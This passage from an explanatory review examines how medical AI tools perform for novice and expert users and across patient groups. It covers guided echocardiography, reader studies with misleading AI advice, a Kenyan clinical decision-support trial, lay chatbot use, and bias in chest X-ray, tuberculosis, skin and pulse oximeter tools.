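| Clinician who reads the AI's output | Novices and experts judging the same cases, with and without the AI | Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong, wrong answers corrected, and right answers abandoned |
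| Layperson who asks a chatbot | People with the chatbot, people with their usual sources, and the chatbot alone | Whether people identify the problem and choose the right level of care, and where the conversation goes wrong |

### Acquiring the image

An echocardiogram, or ultrasound examination of the heart, is a set of standard views that a sonographer obtains by placing the probe at several points on the chest. Guidance software analyses the live picture and shows the operator how to move the probe. Some products also save a clip automatically once the view is good enough.

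*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) tested one such product, HeartFocus, at teaching hospitals in New York and Bordeaux. Eight nurses who had never used ultrasound had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients. Each nurse then scanned 30 patients with AI guidance, and an expert scanned the same 240 patients without it. Five cardiologists reviewed the clips without knowing who had recorded them. A clip counted as diagnostic if at least three cardiologists scored it 3 or higher out of 5.

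All 240 of the nurses' examinations were good enough to answer the trial's four main questions, such as whether the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) was a normal size. The quality of individual clips depended heavily on how the nurses recorded them.

| Recording method | Share of the nurses' clips | Diagnostic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, once the software rated the view good enough | 67.4% | 99.7% |
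| "Best effort", the best clip so far according to the software | 21.3% | 93.9% |
| Manual | 11.3% | 40.5% |

The 99.7% applies only to clips that the software had already approved, so it measures how well the software recognises a good picture. The nurses had guidance throughout and presumably recorded manually when a view was difficult, so the 40.5% doesn't measure how they perform without AI.

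A fairer figure includes every view the nurses attempted. Summed over the trial's ten views, 2,168 of the nurses' 2,400 clips were diagnostic (90.3%), compared with 2,381 of the experts' 2,400 (99.2%). The gap was largest for the inferior vena cava, the vein that returns blood from the lower body, where the nurses succeeded in 77.5% of patients and the experts in 98.3%. No nurses in the trial scanned without AI, so we can't tell from it how much the guidance helped. The maker of HeartFocus funded the trial and employs several of its authors.

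Results were much worse outside hospitals. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, studied 181 people in two rural towns and four remote communities in Australia. Six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers, none with any experience of heart ultrasound, did the scans after about a day of hands-on training. They obtained diagnostic parasternal views (from beside the breastbone) in 72% of patients and diagnostic apical views (from near the tip of the heart) in 55%. A summary box in the article gives 78% and 52%, but the patient counts, 131 and 99 of 181, match 72% and 55%. Only 81 patients (45%) had enough good views from both positions for a complete scan.

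The two studies used different software, and in the Australian study one sonographer scored the images instead of a panel, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the software is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In an earlier trial by Narang and colleagues, nurses in two American hospitals used guidance software from the same company that made the Australian users' software, and they obtained adequate images of the left ventricle in 98.8% of patients. Wright and colleagues suggest that rural staff had less exposure to heart imaging and less day-to-day help from specialists.

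### Did the users in Australia improve with practice?

Wright and colleagues report that complete scans were more likely when a doctor held the probe, with an odds ratio of 3.85. The odds are the number of complete scans divided by the number of incomplete ones. If the other users completed 30% of their scans, for example, an odds ratio of 3.85 would mean that doctors completed about 62%. The odds ratio was 2.86 for a user's 11th scan onwards, and 3.58 for users who made at least 20 scans.

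These three findings largely reflect one person's scans. The two doctors made 110 of the 181 scans, and users with at least 20 scans made 96. If those tallies cover only the scans in this study, one doctor must have made 96 scans and the other 14. The group with at least 20 scans is then a single doctor, and the two doctors also made 90 of the 107 scans that count as a user's 11th or later. The other eight users averaged about nine scans each.

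Such data can show an apparent learning curve even when no operator improves. In a hypothetical example, one operator makes 100 scans with a constant 80% success rate, and eight others make ten scans each with a constant 40% success rate. Among everyone's first ten scans, 40 of 90 succeed (44%). The later scans all come from the busy operator, and 72 of 90 succeed (80%).

Wright and colleagues also ran an analysis that accounted for the similarity between scans by the same operator. The odds ratio for doctors fell from 3.85 to 0.47, with an interval from 0.10 to 2.21, so doctors could be anything from much worse than other users to about twice as good. Scan experience no longer had a significant effect, and the estimate pointed slightly towards worse results with more scans. Wright and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because profession and experience overlapped so much. The paper's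 abstract gives only the original odds ratios, and its discussion still describes a learning curve, which the data can't establish.

To measure learning, an evaluator needs a similar number of scans from each operator and should track each operator's results in order. The HeartFocus trial was better suited to this, with 30 patients per nurse. Quality was already high in the first ten examinations, but the nurses had practised beforehand, so they may have improved fastest before the trial began. Wright and colleagues also summarise a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which a study coordinator trained for two weeks and stopped improving after 40 to 60 scans, though that estimate comes from one person.

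### Does the guidance itself help?

*Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison that the HeartFocus trial lacked. The participants were 14 novices, mostly first-year emergency doctors, and 10 more experienced trainees. Each scanned the upper right abdomen of three volunteers with and without AI, in random order. Doctors check this area for internal bleeding after an injury.

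| | Median time without AI | Median time with AI | All essential structures visible without AI | All essential structures visible with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 53 seconds | 85 seconds | 67% | 63% |
| Experienced trainees | 28 seconds | 44 seconds | 93% | 90% |

The AI slowed both groups and did not significantly improve any of the three aspects of image quality that the investigators checked. With so few participants, they could have missed a moderate improvement. The software labelled organs and graded the picture but, unlike HeartFocus, didn't show the operator which way to move the probe. Lenning and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the skill to act on a poor grade, while experienced trainees had little room to improve.

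Two earlier randomised trials had mixed results. In one, 30 nurses and other staff without ultrasound experience got better images of the same view with automatic grading, but took longer. In the other, labels improved 60 US Army medics' images of two other areas but not of this view. The benefit seems to depend on the kind of guidance and the view, so a result from heart scans may not carry over to the abdomen.

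### Why a good image is not the same as a correct diagnosis

When cardiologists call a clip diagnostic, they mean they would be willing to judge the heart from it, but their judgement may still be wrong. A clear picture taken at a slightly wrong angle can make a chamber look smaller than it is, and the disease may be visible only in a view the novice failed to get. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, makes this point about the 98.8% in the trial by Narang and colleagues. Experts rated whether images were adequate for a few limited questions, and the trial did not measure diagnostic accuracy or patients' health. In the same trial, only 57.5% of the nurses' scans were adequate for judging inferior vena cava size.

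In the study by Huang and colleagues, 96 of 100 patients with suspected heart failure had images good enough for an AI to estimate how strongly the heart was pumping. The AUC for detecting weak pumping was 0.88, which is useful, but when a patient with weak pumping was compared with one without it, the estimates ranked the two wrongly about one time in eight.

Trost and colleagues report that measurements from the nurses' scans correlated strongly with those from the experts' scans. But correlation doesn't detect a consistent error. If every measurement from a nurse's scan were exactly 10% smaller than the expert's, the correlation would still be perfect. Evaluators should therefore also report the average difference between paired measurements, and how many patients with disease each group's scans would have missed. The trials of novice blind sweeps in pregnancy similarly measured the error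 of the final estimate in days.

### Reading the AI's output

In a reader study, novices and experts judge the same cases with and without an AI. Three recent studies split their results by reader experience.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees in South Korea to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. In *Effects of artificial intelligence assistance on endoscopist performance*, Aoyama, Nakajo and colleagues (2025) tested 18 Japanese doctors on videos of the oesophagus, some of which showed early cancer. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 eardrum photographs to 259 Swedish doctors and medical students. The "AI" in this study was fake, and the investigators wrote its answers themselves, 18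 right and 3 wrong, without telling the participants.

| Task and readers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eardrum images (AI alone: 95%)** | | | |
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 11.0 |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 28.8 |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 32.2 |
| **Oesophagus videos (AI alone: 77.2%)** | | | |
| Experts | 72.1% | 79.3% | 7.2 |
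| Non-experts | 65.8% | 73.3% | 7.5 |
| **Eardrum photographs (fake AI: 86%)** | | | |
| Doctors with 11 or more years' experience | 69% | 80% | 11 |
| Doctors with 6–10 years | 64% | 75% | 11 |
| Doctors with up to 5 years | 61% | 73% | 12 |
| Medical students | 64% | 74% | 10 |

In the study by Yi and colleagues, the accuracy gap between professors and junior residents shrank from 24.3 points to 3.1. In the other two studies, all readers gained about the same amount, so the gaps hardly changed. The AI's accuracy relative to the readers' probably explains much of this difference between the studies. Yi and colleagues' Korean AI was 41 points more accurate than the junior residents but only 16 points more accurate than the professors, so the residents had far more to gain by following it. If all readers copied an AI's answers, the gap between them would disappear.

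Junior residents were still right less often than professors when they rejected the AI's advice (8 of 48 cases, or 17%, compared with 11 of 26, or 42%). The smaller gap between the two groups therefore depends on this AI being available and accurate.

The size of the gains is uncertain for other reasons too. All readers did the AI-supported session second, three months after the first, so some of the improvement may come from practice or memory. The test images came from the same hospital as the training images, and the investigators excluded every image on which their two expert graders disagreed. Only three of the readers were professors, and the confidence intervals don't account for differences between individual readers.

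Similar gains in accuracy can also come from different improvements. With AI, the Japanese experts found more cancers, raising their sensitivity from 59.1% to 70.0%, while their specificity, already 93.5%, barely changed. Non-experts found more cancers and also raised fewer false alarms, with sensitivity rising from 56.1% to 63.7% and specificity from 81.9% to 89.2%.

### When the AI is wrong

Hedman and colleagues' fake AI allowed them to measure what happens when readers get bad advice.

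| Readers | AI right (18 images): alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong (3 images): alone | AI wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 or more years | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |
| All | 67% | 83% | 41% | 25% |

Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but that average hides a large drop on the three images where the AI was wrong. The students' accuracy on those images was 17%, worse than if they had guessed among the three possible diagnoses.

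Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often, but that depends on the measure. Students lost about half of their correct answers on these images, while the most experienced doctors lost a little over a third of theirs. In percentage points, however, accuracy fell slightly more among the most experienced doctors (20 points) than among students (18 points). Experience did not protect doctors from the AI's bad advice, although the most experienced still gave more correct answers than students.

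Participants were also poor at telling good advice from bad. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). On the images with wrong advice, their average confidence was 3.2 out of 6 both with and without the AI.

These figures rest on only three misleading images, which were harder than the others even without AI. Participants also saw the AI's answers immediately after judging the same photographs alone, and they would have changed some of their answers on a second look anyway. In the study by Yi and colleagues, 46 correct diagnoses became incorrect in the second session, but in 33 of those cases the reader's first answer had matched the AI's, so the advice can hardly have caused the error. Evaluators should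 have some readers judge the cases twice without AI to measure how often people change their answers on a second look.

The average benefit of an AI depends on how often it is right:

change in accuracy = p × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − p) × (loss when it is wrong)

Here p is the AI's accuracy. For the most experienced Swedish doctors, the gain was 16 points when the AI was right and the loss was 20 points when it was wrong. With p at 18/21, the change is about +11 points, which matches the table. Suppose the same AI were right only half the time on photographs from a cheap camera. If the doctors reacted to it in the same way, they would lose 2 points on those photographs, although a pooled result dominated by better cameras could still show a benefit. Doctors can therefore do worse with the AI than without it on patient groups or devices where the AI performs badly.

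An average can also combine gains for some users with harm to others. Suppose an AI raises novices' accuracy by 15 points and lowers experts' by 5. In a study where novices make three quarters of the diagnoses, average accuracy would rise by 10 points. In a hospital where experts make 80% of the diagnoses, it would fall by 1 point. Every experience group in the three studies above gained on average, but harm to one group is still a possibility to check for. One warning sign was that the Korean professors, after seeing the AI's advice, wrongly diagnosed fluid behind the eardrum more often than the residents did.

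### Experience in working clinics

Unlike the readers in these studies, the clinicians in a 2025 Kenyan trial were seeing patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the trial, which took place in 16 clinics where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. The investigators randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 without it.

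Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the AI's favour, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show that AI reduced treatment failure. Officers with AI did, however, write better notes and record more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied the tool across 39,849 visits in the same clinic network, but theirs was a quality-improvement study and some of them worked for OpenAI.

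Agweyu and colleagues recorded how long each officer had been qualified and had worked for the clinics, but used this only to adjust one of the overall results. Their preplanned subgroup analyses covered patient age, condition and the time of the consultation. Adjusting for experience doesn't show whether the AI helps new officers more than experienced ones. Suppose it lowered new officers' failure rate from 3% to 2% and raised experienced officers' rate from 1% to 2%. If both groups saw equal numbers of patients, the overall failure rate would be 2% with or without AI, and adjustment would still show almost no effect. The investigators would have to estimate the AI's effect separately at each level of experience to detect the difference.

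In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one clinical officer credits the tool with catching a baby's heart defect that she would have missed. Such cases explain why officers may value the tool, but we can't tell from them which officers benefit most.

Ignoring good advice may have been a bigger problem in the clinics than following bad advice. Expert doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Most of these must have involved good advice that the officer did not fully follow. Splitting the responses by experience would show whether new officers need encouragement to use the tool or training in when to distrust it.

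### Laypeople and chatbots

A person without medical training has to give the chatbot its information and lacks the professional knowledge to check its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, imagined being the patient, decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The investigators randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

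When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

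| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to participants | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participants' final answers | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Much of the loss occurred before the model replied. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Participants later added more in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

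People also had trouble using the models' replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

Tests without real users did not predict these failures. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on medical exam questions, while participants using the models scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, these named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would have overestimated how well it works and could not have identified which medical problems would cause trouble.

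The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the old ones could already name conditions in about 95% of cases on their own, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem for that task. A newer model could help more by prompting users for missing symptoms and stating clearly which possibility matters most, but whether it does so well enough has to be tested with real users. Bean and colleagues also recorded participants' education, fluency in English and experience with chatbots. Evaluators of newer models should do the same and break down the results by each of these factors.

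## Comparing performance across patient groups

Evaluators can compare devices or users on the same patients, but patient groups consist of different people, who may also differ in how ill they are, how typical their disease looks and whether they had a confirmatory test. A performance gap between such groups can be hard to interpret, as studies of AI for chest X-rays show.

### Ill patients whom the AI called healthy

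In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large public collections of American chest X-rays and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). The labels the models had to predict included "no finding", meaning the X-ray shows no disease. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients who wrongly got this label.

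Only one collection, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, recorded race and insurance. In it, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, people under 20, black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the combined data, but in the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, men and people over 80 did. The NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its doctors are studying, and its collection included very few people over 80.

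Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alarms, cases in which the model did not label a healthy person "no finding". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore argued that the models labeled people in these groups healthy too often. A model that was simply less accurate for these groups would have made more errors of both kinds.

Vision-language foundation models, a newer type of model that learns from images together with text, have the same problem as the 2021 models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model's underdiagnosis rates on the Boston X-rays differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with high underdiagnosis rates again had few false alarms.

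A different measure can make the same model look biased in the opposite direction. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated how often a "no finding" result was wrong, and by that measure women and younger people tended to do better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and the model wrongly clears 30 of them and correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy ones. Among 1,000 older patients, 500 are ill, and the model wrongly clears 100 of them and correctly clears 400 of the 500 healthy ones. The underdiagnosis rate is 30% for the young and 20% for the old. But only 3.6% of the young patients' "no finding" results are wrong, compared with 20% of the older patients', because far fewer of the young are ill.

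### One curve, two operating points

In December 2025, Sutariya and Petersen trained a new model on the Boston X-rays and again found a significant gap between racial groups in "no finding" specificity. This is the share of ill patients whom the model does not call healthy, so a low value means a high underdiagnosis rate. They found no significant gap in AUC.

To see how both results could be true, they compared the ROC curves of white and black patients. An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. The curves were similar, but the shared threshold put the groups at different points on them.

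For example, suppose a model gives each X-ray a "no finding" score, and a higher score means the X-ray looks healthier. Groups A and B each contain 100 ill and 100 healthy people. Everyone in group B scores one point higher than the matching person in group A.

| The model says "no finding" at a score of | Group A: ill people wrongly cleared | Group A: healthy people cleared | Group B: ill people wrongly cleared | Group B: healthy people cleared |
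|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 30 | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 or more | 10 | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 40 | 10 | 70 |

The model ranks ill and healthy people equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.90 in each. But with a shared threshold of 4, it wrongly clears 30 ill people in group B, compared with 10 in group A. It also raises fewer false alarms in group B, 10 compared with 30. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same pattern. A threshold of 5 for group B would give both groups the same error rates.

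The reanalysis doesn't prove that the real curves are identical. Sutariya and Petersen's test set had 1,757 images, with only about 35 "no finding" images per racial group. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.80 would run from about 0.71 to 0.89, so the reanalysis could have missed a sizeable difference in ranking. The specificity figures are more precise because they are based on roughly 300 ill patients per group.

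Both studies also relied on labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives an example from the Boston collection in which the radiologist reported nothing to suggest pneumonia, yet the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia. Two radiologists who checked a sample of labels from two of the collections often disagreed with them. If such mistakes are more common for one group, they could create or hide a gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raised the same concern and added that the reports may reflect doctors' tendency to underdiagnose some groups.

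In Sutariya and Petersen's skin-lesion test, the differences in accuracy came mostly from base rates, so changing the threshold would have been the wrong response. The chest X-ray gap is in specificity, which doesn't depend on the base rate, so if the labels are right, ill patients in some groups did get a false all-clear more often.

### Groups for whom the whole curve is worse

Evaluators can often tell whether a group's scores are shifted or the model ranks its patients less accurately by looking at sensitivity and specificity together. If two groups share an ROC curve, the one with lower sensitivity must have equal or higher specificity. If one group has lower sensitivity and lower specificity at the same threshold, and the differences aren't due to chance, it has a worse curve, which a separate threshold can't fix.

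HIV can have this effect in tuberculosis screening, because people with weakened immune systems often have less typical X-rays. Chen and colleagues cite a Zambian study in which the AI had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 72% in people without HIV, compared with 82% and 65% in people with it. The gap varies by product. In a pooled analysis of four studies, sensitivity was 13.4 percentage points lower with HIV for both CAD4TB and qXR, whereas the estimate for Lunit was 2.2 points higher and could have been due to chance.

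Performance can also differ between groups defined by medical history rather than demographics. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 24,427 screening mammograms, some from women who had had breast surgery or still had a metal clip from a biopsy. Sensitivity was between 90.0% and 92.1% whether or not women had either, but the false-positive rate was about twice as high in women who did. A breakdown by age and ethnicity alone could not have revealed this difference. Raising the threshold for these women would reduce false positives but miss more cancers.

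### Separate thresholds by age and sex

When groups differ mainly in how their scores are distributed, setting a separate threshold for each group is an obvious remedy. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, tried this in Uganda. They screened 52,835 people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis with portable X-ray machines and qXR, which gives a score from 0 to 1. Many participants were passers-by recruited at markets and transport hubs. For most of the study, the team asked everyone who scored above 0.1 for sputum for laboratory testing.

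The same score indicated a different likelihood of tuberculosis depending on a person's age and sex. Among people who scored 0.9 or more, 37.3% of those under 40 tested positive, compared with 16.4% of those aged 40 or over. Tuberculosis was about equally common in both age groups, but older people had far more lung abnormalities from other causes. Sex mattered because tuberculosis was about four times as common in men as in women.

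Sung and colleagues therefore looked for the score at which 2% of people in each group would test positive, or one case found per 50 laboratory tests. That score was 0.47 for men aged 15 to 39 and 0.53 for older men. For women it was 0.52 at ages 15 to 39 and 0.89 at 40 or over.

They compared these four thresholds with a single threshold of 0.65, chosen to give the same overall specificity, 96.1%. Sensitivity was 76.9% with the four thresholds and 75.0% with the single one. The published percentages fit a total of 316 people with tuberculosis, of whom the four thresholds would detect 243 and the single threshold 237. The difference, about six people, was significant in the main analysis but not in several variations of it.

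| Analysis | Sensitivity, single threshold | Sensitivity, separate thresholds | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, by age and sex | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.046 |
| Thresholds set where 1% test positive | 83.5% | 85.1% | 0.18 |
| Faint ("trace") positives counted as negative | 77.6% | 79.1% | 0.22 |
| People screened early in the study included | 72.4% | 73.4% | 0.21 |
| Thresholds by sex only | 75.0% | 75.9% | 0.55 |
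| Thresholds by age only | 77.2% | 76.6% | 0.48 |

Chen and colleagues call the gain operationally small, which seems right, although separate thresholds for age and sex would cost a programme very little.

The overall gain also hides a loss for older women. Compared with the single threshold of 0.65, the new thresholds are lower for men and younger women but much higher for women aged 40 or over. An older woman with tuberculosis and a score of 0.8 would get a laboratory test under the single threshold but not under the new rule. Of the 93 women of all ages who tested positive, 8 scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The rule makes the best use of a limited number of tests, but it misses more cases among older women. That is uncomfortable because CAD4TB already had lower sensitivity in women (88%) than in men (98%) in a study that Chen and colleagues cite.

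Age and sex are easy to record, and they divide people into only a few groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list reasons why separate thresholds work less well for other attributes. With two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups, a programme would need 60 thresholds, many based on only a few patients. People may also describe their race differently at different times. And if one group's ROC curve is worse everywhere, giving both groups the same error rates requires deliberately making the tool worse for the other group.

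### The people nobody tested

Sung and colleagues had no laboratory results for people who scored below 0.1, who made up 83% of everyone they screened. To calculate sensitivity, they had to assume how many of these people had tuberculosis. Their main assumption was 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study that had tested everyone. They also tried 0.3%, the estimated national rate.

| Assumed rate of tuberculosis below a score of 0.1 | Total cases implied | Cases assumed, not observed | Sensitivity, single threshold | Sensitivity, four thresholds |
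|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 300 | 16 | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| 0.1% | 316 | 32 | 75.0% | 76.9% |
| 0.2% | 348 | 64 | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| 0.3% | 381 | 97 | 62.2% | 63.8% |

The case numbers in the table are calculated from the published percentages. Under every assumption, the single threshold detects 237 people and the four thresholds detect 243; only the number of missed cases changes. The AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.83 when the assumed rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, so an assumption about a few dozen people largely determines whether the tool looks excellent or fairly good. The benefit of separate thresholds is about the same at both rates.

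The assumption has little effect on specificity, but excluding people with low scores lowers it. Sung and colleagues estimated a specificity of 83.6% at a threshold of 0.1. In three earlier evaluations of qXR version 3, specificity ranged from under 50% to 62% at a sensitivity of 90%. These evaluations included only people with a laboratory result, which left out most of the healthy people with clear X-rays.

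Untested people are an even bigger problem for comparisons between groups. Of the people who tested positive in Uganda, 250 of 289 men (87%) and 77 of 93 women (83%) scored 0.5 or more, so a threshold of 0.5 appears slightly more sensitive in men. Suppose that another 40 men and 5 women with tuberculosis scored below 0.1 and were never tested. Sensitivity would then be 76% in men and 79% in women, so the threshold would be slightly more sensitive in women. Sung and colleagues applied one tuberculosis rate to all low scorers, although the rate may well differ between men and women. Testing a random sample of low scorers in each group would settle the question, but the sample would have to be large because the rates are so low.

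### Skin tone in dermatology AI

Developers have trained most AI for skin disease on photographs of light skin. Studies usually group patients by Fitzpatrick type, which runs from I (skin that always burns in the sun) to VI (the darkest skin). *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* reports how often four apps correctly diagnosed the same images, 34 from each of three skin-type groups.

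| App | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 of 34 (29.4%) | 9 of 34 (26.5%) | 6 of 34 (17.7%) |
| Rash Detector | 5 of 34 (14.7%) | 7 of 34 (20.6%) | 5 of 34 (14.7%) |
| Rash ID | 9 of 34 (26.5%) | 8 of 34 (23.5%) | 6 of 34 (17.7%) |
| Skin Scanner | 10 of 34 (29.4%) | 6 of 34 (17.7%) | 8 of 34 (23.5%) |
| All four | 34 of 136 (25.0%) | 30 of 136 (22.1%) | 25 of 136 (18.4%) |

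Overall, accuracy was lowest on the darkest skin, but the lightest and darkest groups differed by only nine correct answers. This difference could easily be due to chance, particularly since the four apps judged the same images. Sensitivity for cancer did not differ significantly between the groups either (P = 0.167). The more urgent finding is that the apps were wrong about three quarters of the time even on the lightest skin.

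Skin-disease models aren't always least accurate on darker skin. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports each model's accuracy on the skin type it handled worst. For the paper's own model, SkinGPT-R1, that was type I, the lightest, at 41.4%. For two competing models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, it was type VI, the darkest, at 28.1% and 9.8%.

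Patients with darker skin may also have different diseases from those in the training photographs. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of skin tone from the effect of disease. They tested four models on 656 images with similar diagnoses across skin tones and found gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis). A model trained on skin cancer did worst on the lightest skin, and a general-purpose image model did worst on the darkest. The cancer model's balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the kinds of cancer images it was trained on, but 0.21 on unfamiliar conditions such as eczema and infections.

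Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. They are probably right about which matters more, but the two effects were measured on different tasks. The skin-tone test had two possible answers, so guessing would score 0.5, and the gap of 0.14 is 28% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The disease test had seven or eight possible answers, so guessing would score far lower, and the fall from 0.62 to 0.21 is about 49% of that distance. After this adjustment, the effect of disease is less than twice that of skin tone, rather than the three times suggested by the raw scores.

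The skin-tone gap is uncertain because each group had only 55 to 77 test images and the investigators subtracted the worst group's result from the best group's. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.1 on average, even if a model were equally accurate for everyone. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that disease matters. It tested a model on 2,500 cases from 22 Californian clinics. According to Kunwor and colleagues, the model's errors followed the type of skin condition more closely than the patients' demographics.

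The number of skin-tone groups also affects the measured gap. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), the same model's largest gap in sensitivity was 26.0 points with three groups and 35.3 points with six. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because a group's sensitivity is an average over the people in it, so splitting every group can widen the gap between best and worst but never narrow it.

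The Fitzpatrick scale distinguishes light skin tones more finely than dark ones, and *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (Shah, Sankhe and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing it for this reason. The scale also describes how skin reacts to sunlight, which is only a rough guide to its colour. A British study of pulse oximeters avoided both problems by measuring skin colour with an instrument.

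### When a device's error depends on the patient

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, so the device's error can depend on the wearer's skin tone. This variation is a problem for any AI tool that uses the readings.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five low-cost oximeter models on 903 intensive-care patients. England's health service had given these models to people with covid-19 to use at home. Staff took a reading just before drawing blood from an artery, and the laboratory measurement of that blood was the reference standard.

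At the same true oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in patients with light skin, depending on the model. This difference had a large effect near the threshold in health service guidance, which told people to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Among patients whose true level was 92% or lower, 1.2% to 26.9% of those with light skin had a reading above 94% across the five models, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% of those with dark skin. False alarms were less common in patients with dark skin.

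Higher readings for everyone in a group would produce this pattern, as in the chest X-ray example. But the AUC tended to fall as skin got darker, so a different threshold would recover only part of the loss. The shift also varied in size with the model and the patient's oxygen level, and Martin and colleagues concluded that no single correction would work for all devices.

The industry's standard accuracy measure, the root mean square error, did not reveal the problem. It is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a patient's true oxygen level is 91% and the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. The measure is 3.0, and about 16% of readings are above 94%. If the readings are also 1.5 points too high on average, the measure rises only to 3.4, but the share above 94% almost doubles to 31%. The real devices also read too low when oxygen levels were high,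 so higher readings in patients with dark skin were sometimes more accurate. Averaging over all oxygen levels therefore let improvements at safe levels offset errors at dangerous ones.

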